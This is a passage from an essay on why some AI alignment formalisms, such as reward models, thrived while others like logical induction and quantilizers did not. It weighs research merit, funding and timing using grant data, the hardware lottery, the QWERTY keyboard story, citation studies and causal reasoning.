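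Ngo replied that researchers learn very little by asking whether a method works, and that he would rather see them study debate out of curiosity. He and Marks disagree about what good science looks like, and the history of the laboratories will not settle that. The baseline argument explains why RLHF came first, but not why so much money stayed with it. Both men have a stake in the dispute, since Marks does the kind of work under attack and Ngo has left it.

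Jan Kulveit, of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, thinks his group would probably have grown larger and more famous had it pursued a subject it chose to drop. At a retreat in early 2023, its members discussed how language models suffered from having no space to write out their thoughts, and what one could do about it. They saw fixing this as an easy way to make models more capable, so they wrote nothing about it and went back to a theory of agents composed of other agents. "You get ~zero credit for steps not taken," Kulveit wrote. The group had trouble keeping people and raising money, though he later added that this described 2023 to 2025 and that its funding has since increased.

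Prestige, like money, may help a formalism survive. One commenter searched YouTube for Ngo and found many talks and podcasts, then searched for Scott Garrabrant, lead author of *Logical Induction*, and found only a couple of presentations. Others disputed that laboratory jobs explain the difference. Oliver Habryka said that in his circle a job at a laboratory damages a person's reputation, and that he would sooner invite Garrabrant to an event. Another reader noted that Yudkowsky and several other well-known writers never worked for a laboratory, and suggested that Garrabrant is less prominent because his work is so technical, which would make his obscurity a result of the formalism's own traits.

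### Grants, papers and missing budgets

In July 2026 one person published a hand-built genealogy of AI safety research that allows a rough check on these stories. It lists 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, each with a year, an organisation or person, a research direction, a source and the compiler's confidence in it. It also includes annual counts of papers in 23 research directions, made by searching titles and abstracts for key phrases.

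Its most striking figure is the fall in the share of events classed as "foundations and strategy", from 67% in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026. This category covers agent foundations (the mathematical study of idealised reasoning and decision-making), research on learning human values, forecasting, and philosophical work on global risks. But the shares represent six of nine events in the first period and about five of the 82 events other than grants and investments in the last. The number of foundations and strategy events hardly changed while the other categories grew. The compiler also searched the recent years much more thoroughly than the early ones, so the fall in share is weak evidence that anyone abandoned foundational work.

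The genealogy also lists 79 grants worth $764 million in total. The largest sources are:

| Funder | Recorded grants, in millions of dollars | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving | 177 | Philanthropy |
| UK AI Security Institute | 159 | Government |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 144 | Philanthropy |
| ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency | 74 | Government |
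| Future of Life Institute | 39 | Philanthropy |
| Canada's AI safety institute | 37 | Government |

Open Philanthropy's grants include the $30 million for OpenAI, $55 million over five years to found a policy centre at Georgetown University, and $5.6 million for the Berkeley centre where Stuart Russell and colleagues developed assistance games. Nearly all of the money was philanthropic until 2020. National institutes began to spend on a similar scale from about 2023. The compiler's conclusion that government has overtaken philanthropy holds only for these recent years. Over the whole period, philanthropic grants total about $415 million and government programmes $339 million, and several of the government figures are announced budgets, some of which may remain unspent.

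If grants bought attention, research directions with more money should have more papers. The compiler tested this by dividing each direction's papers per dollar by the average for the field:

$$\text{ratio}=\frac{\text{papers in the direction}\,/\,\text{grants to the direction}}{\text{papers in all directions}\,/\,\text{grants to all directions}}.$$

A ratio of 1 means that a direction has as many papers as its grants would predict. Interpretability's ratio is about 37. It received only $1 million in recorded grants, yet its annual paper count rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025. Agent foundations and scalable oversight received more money than their papers would predict. Taken at face value, these figures are evidence against the simple view that researchers followed the grants.

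However, the genealogy leaves out what laboratories spend internally, so it misses the sponsors of reward modelling, which were the richest in the field. The list contains no grants for the subject, even though the number of papers on RLHF and related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. Interpretability has the same problem to some degree, since Anthropic has employed a team on it under Chris Olah since its early years and Google DeepMind paid for Gemma Scope.

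The ratio also leaves out private investment, which the compiler keeps separate from grants because investors expect a return. Goodfire, an interpretability company founded in 2024, raised $50 million. Counting that money as backing would cut the ratio from 37 to roughly 0.8, slightly below the average for the field, so this one investment is enough to reverse the finding. But it cannot have caused the growth in interpretability papers before 2024. If sponsorship explains that growth, it most likely came through laboratory salaries.

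The paper counts also depend heavily on the search terms. When the compiler removed the word "interpretability" from the search because it caught so much ordinary machine learning, the count fell severalfold. A search for "agent foundations" misses older papers because the term is newer than the research. About $84 million of the grants went to general purposes or mixed programmes, and some of that money may have paid for interpretability. The ratio of 37 is therefore best taken as evidence that *philanthropic* money did not drive the subject's growth, and it is very weak evidence about sponsors in general.

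### Who pays for formal work in late 2026

A mathematician who wants to develop an alignment formalism now has more places to apply than in 2016, and the British government funds two of the largest. The UK AI Security Institute's recorded funding is £100 million for its original taskforce and roughly $34 million for the Alignment Project, its research grants programme. OpenAI and Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, also fund the project, so its money is only partly public. Irving has since joined the institute. ARIA has budgeted £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme set up to seek mathematical guarantees about how AI systems behave.

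Among private funders, Coefficient Giving says it spent about $50 million on technical safety in 2024, although its grants database shows about $28 million. In 2025 it announced a further $40 million call for technical proposals. That November it took its new name and reorganised into 13 funds open to many donors; until then it had relied on one main donor, Good Ventures. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $35 million in 2025 and announced between $20 million and $40 million for 2026. Most of this money goes to safety work other than formal theory, such as testing models and training researchers, and the published totals don't show how much formal theory receives.

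Laboratories also pay for some theory directly, as DeepMind did with causal influence diagrams. The laboratories' staff and shareholders could become much larger donors. One commenter on *What just happened?* expected that if Anthropic gave away $5 billion in a year, the money would go to people who already had status or knew how to entertain the donors.

The new money makes it possible to test the sponsorship view. If a lack of backing hindered formal theory, theory should recover over the next few years, even if the mathematics doesn't change and no company finds a use for it. There are a few early signs of movement, such as the growth of Kulveit's group and Christiano's recent return to working mostly on theory. But new grants are themselves a form of backing, so they will count as evidence of survival only if people outside the funded groups go on to use the results.

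## The view that timing decided

The case for timing is that a formalism succeeds if it is available when the tools it needs have just been developed. Nobody could have trained a chatbot with the Bradley–Terry model in 1952, even with generous funding, because the method needed a neural network to compute the scores and a language model whose answers were worth comparing, and neither existed in usable form. Somebody still had to pay for the work once those tools existed, but by then several organisations could, and if one declined another would probably have tried. Christiano's belief that someone was bound to develop RLHF sooner or later fits this account at least as well as it fits his own emphasis on fundamentals.

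### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) introduced the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is deep neural networks, which had little success for decades until suitable hardware became available.

Most of the necessary algorithms were old. By her dating, researchers invented backpropagation, which works out how much each parameter contributes to the error, in 1963. By 1989 they had combined it with convolutional networks, the design that later transformed image recognition. But neural networks needed more arithmetic than the available hardware could handle. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs needs a million multiplications for every example. These are independent, so a suitable machine could do them in parallel,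 but general-purpose processors did only a few at a time and quickly ran out of memory bandwidth. Researchers had already argued in essays from the early 1980s that neural networks needed massively parallel machines. Attempts to build some in the late 1980s and 1990s had little success because there was no consumer market to pay for them.

Video games provided the market for graphics processors (GPUs), which do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. In the 2000s researchers began to use them for neural networks. In 2012 Google needed 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another paper reported doing the same task with two ordinary cores and four GPUs. The gamers who had paid for the chips had no interest in neural networks, which makes this a much clearer case of timing than anything in the history of RLHF.

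In *The Grand Illusion* (2023), Mince, Dinh and colleagues, including Hooker, measured how much researchers lose by departing from the usual combination of chip and software. They chose just over 60 functions from each of three popular machine-learning libraries and ran the functions' own tests on a GPU and on a TPU, a chip Google designed for neural networks. On the TPU, 44% of the PyTorch functions failed some or all of their tests. Of the 43 that ran on both chips, 81% were more than ten times slower on the TPU. One sorting function took 0.16 milliseconds on the GPU and 948 on the TPU. The 20 most popular functions failed about as often as the rest, so heavy use had not led anyone to fix them. JAX, a library Google built with the TPU in mind, had a failure rate of only 3%.

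These tests used short functions rather than long training runs, so they probably overstate the slowdown in real projects. They also date from 2023, and the software has changed since. But they suggest why some formalisms are easier to try than others. The reward model's loss uses the same operations as any other neural network, so an engineer can test it in an afternoon with standard code. An assistance game requires planning over a machine's uncertain beliefs about a person, which standard libraries and chips support much less well.

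The date of a comparison can even change which idea looks better. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares transformers, the networks behind current language models, with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one step at a time. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. The transformer's advantage would have looked decisive to someone with a large computer but only useful to someone with a small one. The choice between two common optimisers showed no such effect, so the dependence on scale isn't universal.

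Some recent evidence also suggests that having more hardware matters more than having newer hardware. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) examines 5,357 papers from leading language-processing conferences, 111 of which won awards. Having ten times as many GPUs was associated with about 1.7 times the odds of an award, while having a newer generation of GPU made no clear difference. This seems to fit the sponsorship explanation better than the timing one. However, all the papers date from 2020 to 2025, when GPUs were already standard, so they can't show what happens when a new kind of tool arrives. The correlation also doesn't show that the extra GPUs caused the awards.

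### Deep reinforcement learning, then language models

Two such arrivals mattered most for alignment. The first was deep reinforcement learning, which combines neural networks with learning by trial and error. In 2013 DeepMind showed that a single method could learn several Atari games from screen pixels, and in 2016 its AlphaGo program beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Earlier reinforcement learning systems had mostly been limited to small problems or relied on hand-chosen features.

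Deep reinforcement learning supplied both parts that the reward model had lacked. A network could now score raw behaviour, and an agent could learn to maximise that score. The 2017 experiment on Atari games and simulated robots used these parts, though researchers had been training systems on people's preferences for years. Deep reinforcement learning also gave more abstract work something to apply to. A definition of an agent that does not learn to resist being switched off is easier to take seriously when agents are visibly learning strategies that nobody programmed.

 

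But six of the ten formalisms compared at the start had this advantage, since they appeared in 2016 or 2017. They fared very differently, so good timing was not enough by itself. The new tools also had to supply what the formalism lacked. Logical induction lacked an efficient algorithm, and better game-playing agents did not provide one.

Language models that could follow instructions came later, with GPT-3 in 2020 and InstructGPT in 2022. Christiano's first attempt with a language model, months after the 2017 experiment, had not seemed worth scaling up. Five years later, OpenAI applied much the same formalism to a far larger model and turned the result into a product. This is probably the best evidence for timing in the history of alignment, because the idea and the sponsor stayed the same while the tools changed. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI had paid for the larger model,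 so its sponsorship was partly responsible for the good timing.

Stronger language models also made it practical to test ideas that depend on machines using ordinary language. Debate had been proposed by 2018, when no system could argue a difficult question in prose. Methods in which one AI model judges another's answers also needed models that were better with language than those available then.

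### Expected deadlines

Timing can also work through forecasts. Suppose a funder thinks that alignment research is useful only if researchers finish it before very powerful AI arrives. If the chance of arrival is the same every year and the median wait is $m$ years, a project that takes $T$ years finishes in time with probability

$$P(\text{in time})=2^{-T/m}.$$

If the median time remaining is 30 years, a two-year engineering project has a 95% chance of finishing in time and a 15-year theory project has a 71% chance. The theory project deserves equal priority if its results would be about 1.35 times as valuable. If the median is five years, the chances fall to 76% and 12.5%, and the theory's results must be about six times as valuable. The case for funding the theory is then much weaker, even though nobody has found a flaw in it. Wentworth's view that interpretability needed far more time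 was a similar judgment about timing.

The calculation assumes that faster AI progress leaves $T$ unchanged and that unfinished work is worthless. Neither assumption fits Britain's Safeguarded AI programme well. ARIA (2025) reported that AI had advanced faster than the programme's designers expected. The programme's director, David Dalrymple, responded by expanding the mathematical toolkit and dropping plans to invest in specialised AI systems that would use it. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* reports that £18 million was moved away from fine-tuning such systems. By May 2026, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme was concentrating on tools and their use in cybersecurity.

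So the machine learning part of the programme lost its funding because of a shorter deadline, and the formal part gained. That makes sense if general-purpose models will soon be able to use the tools without special training. It is less reassuring for agent foundations, because tools for checking software can become useful much sooner than a theory of idealised reasoning. Short deadlines seem to hurt formal work to the extent that it is slow.

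### Lock-in and the QWERTY keyboard

An early advantage may persist after the conditions behind it have gone. Economists call this path dependence, and their most famous example is the QWERTY keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) traced the layout to Christopher Sholes, who rearranged the keys of his typewriter so that its typebars would clash less often. By the 1890s other designs had removed that problem. Some rival machines had the letters DHIATENSOR in the home row, which can spell over 70% of English words, yet their makers began to offer QWERTY too.

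David's explanation has three parts. Keyboards and typists' skills had to match, so offices bought the machines that typists knew. Each new QWERTY machine made the layout more worthwhile to learn, which brought down the cost of using it. Typists could not easily relearn, whereas manufacturers could change their keys cheaply. Touch typing developed on QWERTY machines in the late 1880s, which gave the layout a small lead, and that lead grew until the industry settled on what David called "the wrong system".

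*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was the wrong standard. David had cited wartime US Navy experiments on a rival layout by August Dvorak, in which faster typing repaid the cost of retraining within ten days. According to Liebowitz and Margolis's account of the Navy report in *Typing Errors* (Reason magazine, 1996), typists who switched to Dvorak became 75% faster, against 28% for those who had more training on QWERTY. But the two gains were calculated differently, and one of the differences cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. According to a later investigator, Dvorak had run the experiment himself, and he owned the patent on the layout.

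Earle Strong ran a more careful test for the US government in the 1950s. Ten typists needed well over 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to type as fast on the Dvorak layout as they had on QWERTY. They then improved more slowly than a matched group that continued with QWERTY.

In *Path Dependence*, Puffert accepts that switching from QWERTY to Dvorak would not be worthwhile, but notes that Liebowitz and Margolis never answered David's point about who taught touch typing. History may therefore have decided which keyboard won, even if the losing one was hardly better. Puffert cites estimates of Dvorak's advantage from 2% to about 10%.

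A small model by the economist W. Brian Arthur shows that an inferior option can win in principle. Method A is worth $10+0.1n$ to its next user and method B is worth $4+0.3n$, where $n$ is the number of people already using that method. The first person chooses A, since 10 is more than 4. B still has no users, so everyone after that chooses A too. After 90 adoptions A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 if everyone had started with it. Liebowitz and Margolis objected that B's owner could pay people to start. This is a good objection for keyboards, but it is weaker for alignment formalisms because nobody owns a mathematical definition or can expect to recover the cost of promoting it, so a philanthropist would have to pay.

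Still, the model only shows what could happen. A claim that a formalism lost through bad luck needs evidence that it was better, or would have become better with the same development. Deep neural networks meet this standard because they eventually won on the tasks where they had failed. The replacements for Britain's small coal wagons probably meet it too. Puffert reports an estimate that modern wagons would have cut railway operating costs by about 56%, yet the old ones stayed in use until after the Second World War. No comparable evidence exists for assistance games or quantilizers. *The Giant Hippocampus*, a 2026 paper on AI architectures, similarly says that suitable hardware helped transformers dominate, but that this does not prove the alternatives were superior.

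David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, objected to placing the whole burden of proof on those who suspect a bad outcome. People who think the market chose well, or nearly so, are also making a claim about alternatives that nobody has tried. He is right, and the same point applies to reward models. Their success doesn't show that they were the best available choice in 2017.

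Lock-in does not seem very strong here, though. Developers took up direct preference optimisation within months of seeing it work, and then moved much of their training to automatic rewards. Both changes let them keep most of their existing data, code or staff. A formalism that needed new versions of all three would be much harder to switch to.

### Dormant ideas and a test of the timing view

Research on citations offers a way to look for ideas that arrived too early. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, searched 22 million papers for those that attracted little notice for years and then a great deal. They drew a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year, $c_0$, to its peak of $c_{t_m}$ citations in year $t_m$, and added up how far the actual citations $c_t$ fell below the line:

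$$B=\sum_{t=0}^{t_m}\frac{\frac{c_{t_m}-c_0}{t_m}\,t+c_0-c_t}{\max\{1,c_t\}}.$$

A paper whose citations rise steadily to their peak has $B=0$. One with no citations for ten years and then a peak of 20 has $B=90$, which puts it in the top 1%. If the same peak comes after 40 years, $B$ is 390, high enough for the top 1,000.

Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on what became principal component analysis, a way of summarising data with fewer variables, began to be cited heavily in 2002. A 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on quantum mechanics did so in 1994, so fame does not guarantee prompt attention. Among the top 1,000 papers, about 80% received at least three quarters of their citations from other disciplines. This suggests that many were revived when researchers in another field found a use for them. Formal methods can follow the same pattern. *Recent Advances in Text Analysis* (2024) gives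 two statistical methods from the mid-1990s as examples, the lasso and the false discovery rate.

These studies don't establish that new tools caused the revivals. Ke and colleagues leave the general cause open, and *Delayed Recognition* lists weak promotion and the author's low standing among the proposed reasons for neglect, which are closer to sponsorship than to timing. Revival is also rare under stricter definitions, and some forgotten papers don't merit it. *Identifying “hot papers” and papers with “delayed recognition” in large-scale datasets* cites an estimate of 1.3 papers in 10,000, and *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* reports that a deeply neglected paper's chance of revival falls rapidly as the neglect continues.

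If timing decides which formalisms survive, a dormant one should revive once the tools it needs become available, even without a new sponsor. Someone should name the missing tool in advance, because otherwise a defender of any neglected idea can say that the right tools do not exist yet. The new users should also come from outside the group that invented the formalism. Singular learning theory, which alignment researchers took up more than a decade after Watanabe's book, looks like such a revival, although it also gained a sponsor.

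Quantilizers seem to contradict the prediction. Since about 2022, language models have supplied the candidate actions that quantilizers need and reward models have supplied the scores, yet research on quantilizers remains sparse. Developers often draw many answers from a model and keep the one with the highest score, which is the practice quantilizers were meant to replace. RLHF's penalty for drifting from the starting model already limits the damage from a flawed score, so developers may have had little need for quantilizers by the time the tools for them arrived.

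## Why the three explanations are hard to tell apart

Quantilizers may have failed to catch on because they had little to add to RLHF, because they lacked a sponsor or because they came too early. All three explanations could be true at once, because merit, money and timing influence one another. The history of a single formalism can't separate them, and comparing many helps less than one might expect.

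### How the causes connect

This diagram is a simplification, with each arrow running from a cause to an effect.

```
Traits ---> Tractability ---> Use ---> Citations
              ^     |          ^           ^
              |     v          |           |
Timing -------+-> Sponsorship -+-----------+
```

Tractability is how easily people can get a formalism to work with the tools they have. It depends on both the formalism's traits and timing, as the long wait between the Bradley–Terry formula and RLHF shows. Sponsors tend to prefer work that shows results, and a new tool such as GPT-3 also brings money into the field. People use a formalism more when it is tractable or sponsored, and that use leads to citations. Sponsorship also leads to citations directly, since a laboratory's staff write papers about their own methods.

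Nguyen, Schmid and Stuart (2019) explain in *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher* that no chain of arrows in a formal causal diagram may lead from a variable back to itself. History contains such loops. For example, OpenAI's money made reward models more tractable, which attracted more money. Researchers can remove the loop by dating each step, so that tractability in 2017 affects sponsorship in 2018, which affects tractability in 2020, but few formalisms have a record that detailed.

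Timing confounds the link between sponsorship and use, meaning that it influences both. When good tools appear, a formalism becomes easier to use and easier to fund, so funded formalisms would do better than unfunded ones even if the money had no effect.

*Twin Papers* (Sato, Yamada and Kashima, 2022) shows how a confounder can mislead. It tests whether the word "learning" in a title brings a paper more citations, using papers from two leading conferences in theoretical computer science and two in machine learning. Papers with the word had about 10% more citations, averaged on a logarithmic scale. But machine learning papers use the word more often and also attract more citations, whatever their titles. Between pairs of papers that cite each other, which are usually parallel work on the same problem, the difference was about −1%. Comparing logical induction with reward models by citation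 counts has the same problem, since the first belongs to theory and the second to machine learning.

If a formalism's good traits attract a sponsor and the sponsor secures its survival, sponsorship is a mediator, meaning a step through which the traits affect survival. Estimating the effect of sponsorship requires comparing formalisms with equally good traits, because differences in traits would otherwise confound the estimate. But comparing only formalisms with equal sponsorship would not capture the full effect of traits, because it leaves out whatever they achieved by attracting sponsors.

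If sponsorship itself attracts citations, citation counts are a flawed measure of a formalism's survival. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) examined nearly 50,000 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Among those from 2018 to 2022, the median paper had 86 citations if a company had funded it, 44 if it had only other funders, and 10 if it acknowledged no funding. The same pattern would appear whether funding attracts citations or companies fund promising work. Funding was also a poor predictor of any particular paper's citations. The correlation was 0.133, which corresponds to less than 2% of the variation (the paper gives 13.3%, but the share is the square of the correlation). Company-funded papers cited one another more than other papers cited them, but the tendency to cite within the group was even stronger among publicly funded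 and unfunded papers.

Self-citation may matter more. Sato and colleagues found that papers whose own authors cited them later had about 2.5 times as many citations as twins whose authors did not. Part of the difference is the self-citations themselves, and authors presumably return to their more promising ideas. But a laboratory that keeps a team on one formalism for five years will produce many self-citations, whether or not anyone else uses the formalism.

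### Forty invented formalisms

Suppose there are 40 formalisms, of which 20 have good traits. Sponsors back 16 of those 20 and 4 of the rest. In one imaginary world only traits matter: 60% of formalisms with good traits survive, and 10% of the others. In a second world only backing matters, at the same rates. The expected numbers of survivors are:

| Formalisms | Number | Survivors if only traits matter | Survivors if only backing matters |
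|---|---|---|---|
| Good traits, backed | 16 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Good traits, not backed | 4 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| Poor traits, backed | 4 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Poor traits, not backed | 16 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

In the first world, 10 of the 20 backed formalisms survive (50%) and 4 of the 20 unbacked ones do (20%), so backing appears to more than double a formalism's chances even though it has no effect. In the second world, 50% of formalisms with good traits survive and 20% of those with poor traits do, even though traits have no effect. Both worlds have 14 survivors, and 32 of the 40 formalisms fare equally well in each. The worlds differ only in the eight mismatched cases, which have either good traits and no sponsor or poor traits and a sponsor.

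By Bayes' rule, each observation multiplies the odds between two explanations by how much likelier it is under one than under the other. For a formalism that had good traits and no sponsor, and failed,

$$\frac{P(\text{backing}\mid\text{failure})}{P(\text{traits}\mid\text{failure})}=\frac{P(\text{backing})}{P(\text{traits})}\times\frac{0.9}{0.4}.$$

So each such failure multiplies the odds for the backing explanation by 2.25. Three multiply them by about 11, which would take someone from even odds to 92% confidence. But a strong, unbacked formalism that survived multiplies the odds for traits by 6 (0.6/0.1), so one survivor outweighs two failures. For weak formalisms with a sponsor, a survivor multiplies the odds for backing by 6, and a failure multiplies the odds for traits by 2.25.

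On these assumptions, eight mismatched cases would typically produce odds of about 180 to 1 in favour of the true explanation. A handful of cases would be enough if historians could find them all, grade them correctly and treat them as independent.

### Missing failures and biased grades

Formalisms that had neither a sponsor nor any success leave few traces, which leads to survivorship bias, the error of judging from the cases that lasted because the others are hard to find. Suppose only backing matters, and ten of 100 formalisms with good traits but no sponsor survive. A historian who finds all ten survivors but only a quarter of the 90 failures sees a survival rate of 31%, three times the true one, and credits the traits for it. If the traits explanation predicts 60% survival, a historian who ignores the missing failures would multiply the odds in favor of traits by 6 for each survivor.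 One who knew what share of the failures was missing and corrected for it would multiply them by only 2.8. Nobody knows that share for alignment formalisms.

In the London Business School interview *What makes your ideas succeed?*, Michaël Bikard, who studies innovation, gives an example from medicine. In 1976 Eugene Goldwasser of the University of Chicago purified erythropoietin, a hormone that regulates red blood cell production. He tried to interest companies in it, but they turned him down. Five years later a start-up now called Amgen took on the project, which led to one of the most successful drugs in the history of biotechnology. In 1980 an outsider could not have told whether the companies were missing an opportunity or sensibly declining a bad one. We know the answer only because somebody eventually tried, and when nobody tries an idea, we don't find out whether it was a missed opportunity.

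Selection can also make unrelated things look correlated. *Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes*, a work on genetic data, illustrates this with an ear, nose and throat clinic. Even if ear and throat infections are unrelated in the population, a patient at the clinic who has no ear infection is more likely to have a throat infection, since something brought the patient there. Now suppose that good traits and sponsorship are unrelated, with ten formalisms in each of the four combinations, and that people remember a formalism only if it had good traits, a sponsor or both. Half of the sponsored formalisms they remember have good traits, and all of the unsponsored ones do. Anyone working from memory would wrongly conclude that sponsors tend to choose weaker formalisms. Some of unsponsored theory's reputation for depth may come from this effect.

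Hindsight bias distorts the grading of traits, because people who know how something turned out tend to think it was obvious beforehand. Courts can face the same problem in patent cases, when they have to decide whether an invention they have already seen was obvious at the time. Mandel (2006), in *Patently Non-Obvious*, ran an experiment on such decisions and found a far larger distortion than expected. Jury instructions that described the bias and warned against it did not reduce it.

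Graders who know that reward models succeeded will probably rate their traits too highly and look harder for faults in formalisms that failed. If a grader marks down a strong, unbacked formalism because it failed, it joins the 16 with poor traits and no sponsor, which would have failed whether merit or backing decided survival. Its failure then no longer counts as evidence for the backing explanation. Logical induction is less exposed to this bias than most formalisms, because Garrabrant and colleagues published its drawbacks themselves in 2016.

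Multiplying by 2.25 for each failure also assumes that the failures are independent. Logical induction, quantilizers and infra-Bayesianism all came from MIRI. If one fact about MIRI, such as the audience its researchers wrote for, explains the limited use of all three, they count as roughly one failure. The right factor is then closer to 2.25 than to 11.

Neither imaginary world is realistic, since real effects are mixed. Bikard and Marx (2017), in *Bridging Academia and Industry*, tracked citations from patents to about 10 million academic articles. They found that discoveries made in geographic hubs were of higher quality and more applied, and also that firms paid them disproportionate attention. Formalisms may likewise need both merit and sponsorship. Suppose 60% survive if they have both, and 10% otherwise. A strong formalism without a sponsor then fails 90% of the time, the same rate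 as if only sponsorship mattered, so these cases can't distinguish the two possibilities. Weak formalisms with sponsors can, because 60% of them survive if only sponsorship matters and 10% if both are needed.

Timing is a third factor, and three yes-or-no factors make eight combinations. The comparison at the start covers only ten formalisms, six of which date from 2016 or 2017. Timing therefore varies very little, although this makes those six easier to compare on traits and sponsorship.

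### Two counterfactual questions

The claim that sponsorship decided the outcome can mean that reward models would have faded without OpenAI's support, or that a different formalism would have flourished with it. Either reading can be true even if the other is false. The table shows the chances of survival before and after each change in sponsorship in the three imaginary worlds.

| Change | Only traits matter | Only backing matters | Both are needed |
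|---|---|---|---|
| A strong formalism loses its sponsor | 60% → 60% | 60% → 10% | 60% → 10% |
| A strong formalism gains that sponsor | 60% → 60% | 10% → 60% | 10% → 60% |
| A weak formalism gains that sponsor | 10% → 10% | 10% → 60% | 10% → 10% |

If a formalism needed both merit and sponsorship to survive, then reward models owed their survival to OpenAI, but OpenAI could not have made just any formalism succeed. Its choice would still have mattered a great deal if there was a second strong candidate. People who argue about "merit or sponsorship" can easily agree on all this without noticing.

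Each question is also too vague to answer as it stands. "Without OpenAI" could mean that nobody backed reward models, or that DeepMind, which took part in the 2017 experiments, carried on alone. If someone was bound to develop RLHF eventually, only the first scenario would have made much difference. The answer for "with another formalism" depends on which formalism, and on whether OpenAI would have given it engineers and a product launch or only a few salaries, as it did with iterated amplification.

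If merit works mainly by attracting sponsors, there may be no single answer to how much of a formalism's survival each explains. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary student, Bo, whose readiness for college rises from 4 to 9 on a ten-point scale after a preparation course. The course also raises Bo's self-awareness. Had self-awareness stayed low, the course would have raised readiness only to 7, so 3 of the 5 points came directly from the course and 2 through self-awareness. But one could equally well start by raising Bo's self-awareness without the course, which generally gives different shares. The two methods are sure to agree only if the direct and indirect effects don't interact, which Nguyen and colleagues call an arbitrary assumption.

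If formalisms need both merit and a sponsor to survive, the effect of each depends heavily on the other. In the example of 40, sponsors back 80% of strong formalisms and 20% of weak ones. 50% of the strong ones survive and 10% of the weak ones, so merit adds 40 percentage points. If strong formalisms had only the weak ones' 20% chance of a sponsor, their survival rate would drop to 20%, which suggests that merit contributes 10 points directly and 30 through sponsors. If weak formalisms instead had the strong ones' 80% chance, still only 10% would survive, which suggests that sponsors contribute nothing and merit contributes all 40 points directly. Both calculations are correct, so sponsorship's share is either three quarters or zero, depending on the order of the steps.

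The explanations are hard to tell apart even if only backing directly affects survival. If sponsors choose formalisms for their good traits, those traits still raise survival from 20% to 50%, and a supporter of the merit view could fairly credit merit for the increase. But merit would not explain the same figures if sponsors had other reasons that happened to coincide with good traits, such as a habit of hiring from strong university departments.

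Nguyen and colleagues distinguish explaining an effect from predicting what an intervention would do. The second aim is often easier to state. A funder considering logical induction doesn't need to divide the credit for RLHF's survival among merit, sponsorship and timing, only to estimate how much the use of logical induction would grow with more funding.

### Designs that could separate the causes

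An ideal experiment would launch the same formalism twice, once with a sponsor and once without. Simultaneous discoveries are the closest historical equivalent. Bikard (2020) argues in *Idea twins* that researchers usually can't observe a project's intrinsic potential, but that this potential is almost the same when two teams make the same discovery. Elisha Gray and Alexander Bell disclosed the telephone on the same day, but few people have heard of Gray. To find modern cases, Bikard searched for papers that other scientists regularly cite side by side, a sign that the papers share credit for a discovery. His public dataset contains 10,927 pairs, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist*.

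An earlier study, Bikard's *Made in academia* (2018), compared 39 sets of twin papers, mostly in the life sciences, each with at least one paper from a university and one from a company. In the 479 patents that cited one or more of these papers, inventors were 23% less likely to cite the academic paper. When they cited only one twin, they chose the company's twice as often.

Several of his precautions would suit a study of formalisms. He excluded patents from any organisation that employed one of a paper's authors, so companies could not inflate the count by citing their own papers. He also hired ten postdoctoral researchers to compare the manuscripts with the names removed. They found the academic papers more detailed, if anything, and no significant difference in theory, sophistication or clarity. For 24 of the 39 sets, the journals had published the twins back to back.

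The result still doesn't show that inventors were unfair to universities. Some told Bikard that academic findings often fail when a company tries to repeat them, so a company's name may have been real evidence of quality. A laboratory's name on an alignment paper could also be evidence, for instance that somebody has run the method on a large model. Bikard also points out that a study of twins can't show what happens to a discovery with only one source, as most formalisms have.

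Twins are also rare. His search began with 17 million pairs of papers and ended with 720 that other scientists always cited side by side. In 49 of those, one paper came from a university and the other from a company. Alignment research has a far smaller literature, so someone has to choose near-twins by hand, such as preference learning and assistance games, and that person usually knows how both turned out. Sato and colleagues warn that the members of a pair can also affect each other. The success of one may bring readers to the other or take them away.

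Sudden losses of funding can help show whether a formalism would survive without its sponsor. The cause of the loss matters, because a bankrupt funder stops paying for good and bad work alike, whereas one that has lost confidence stops paying for whatever is doing badly. Researchers could compare the formalisms that lost money with similar ones that kept it. Suppose papers by outsiders fell from 20 a year to 8 in the first group, and from 20 to 16 in the second. The loss of funding would then account for 8 of the first group's 12-paper drop. This probably understates the effect of sponsorship, because a formalism funded for five years keeps its software, its textbook chapters and the people who trained on it after the money stops.

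Warning people about hindsight bias doesn't remove it, so the people who grade traits should not know the outcome. Statisticians or economists could do the grading, since alignment researchers would recognise most of the formalisms at once. They would read a short description of each formalism, without its name, sponsor or later history, and judge how much computation and data it needs and how well it tolerates false assumptions. Assessments written before the outcome are an easier substitute, provided that the historian also looks for the ones that proved wrong, such as the common belief before 2017 that human comparisons were too expensive. Researchers who study prestige use the same principle when they change only the name on a paper.

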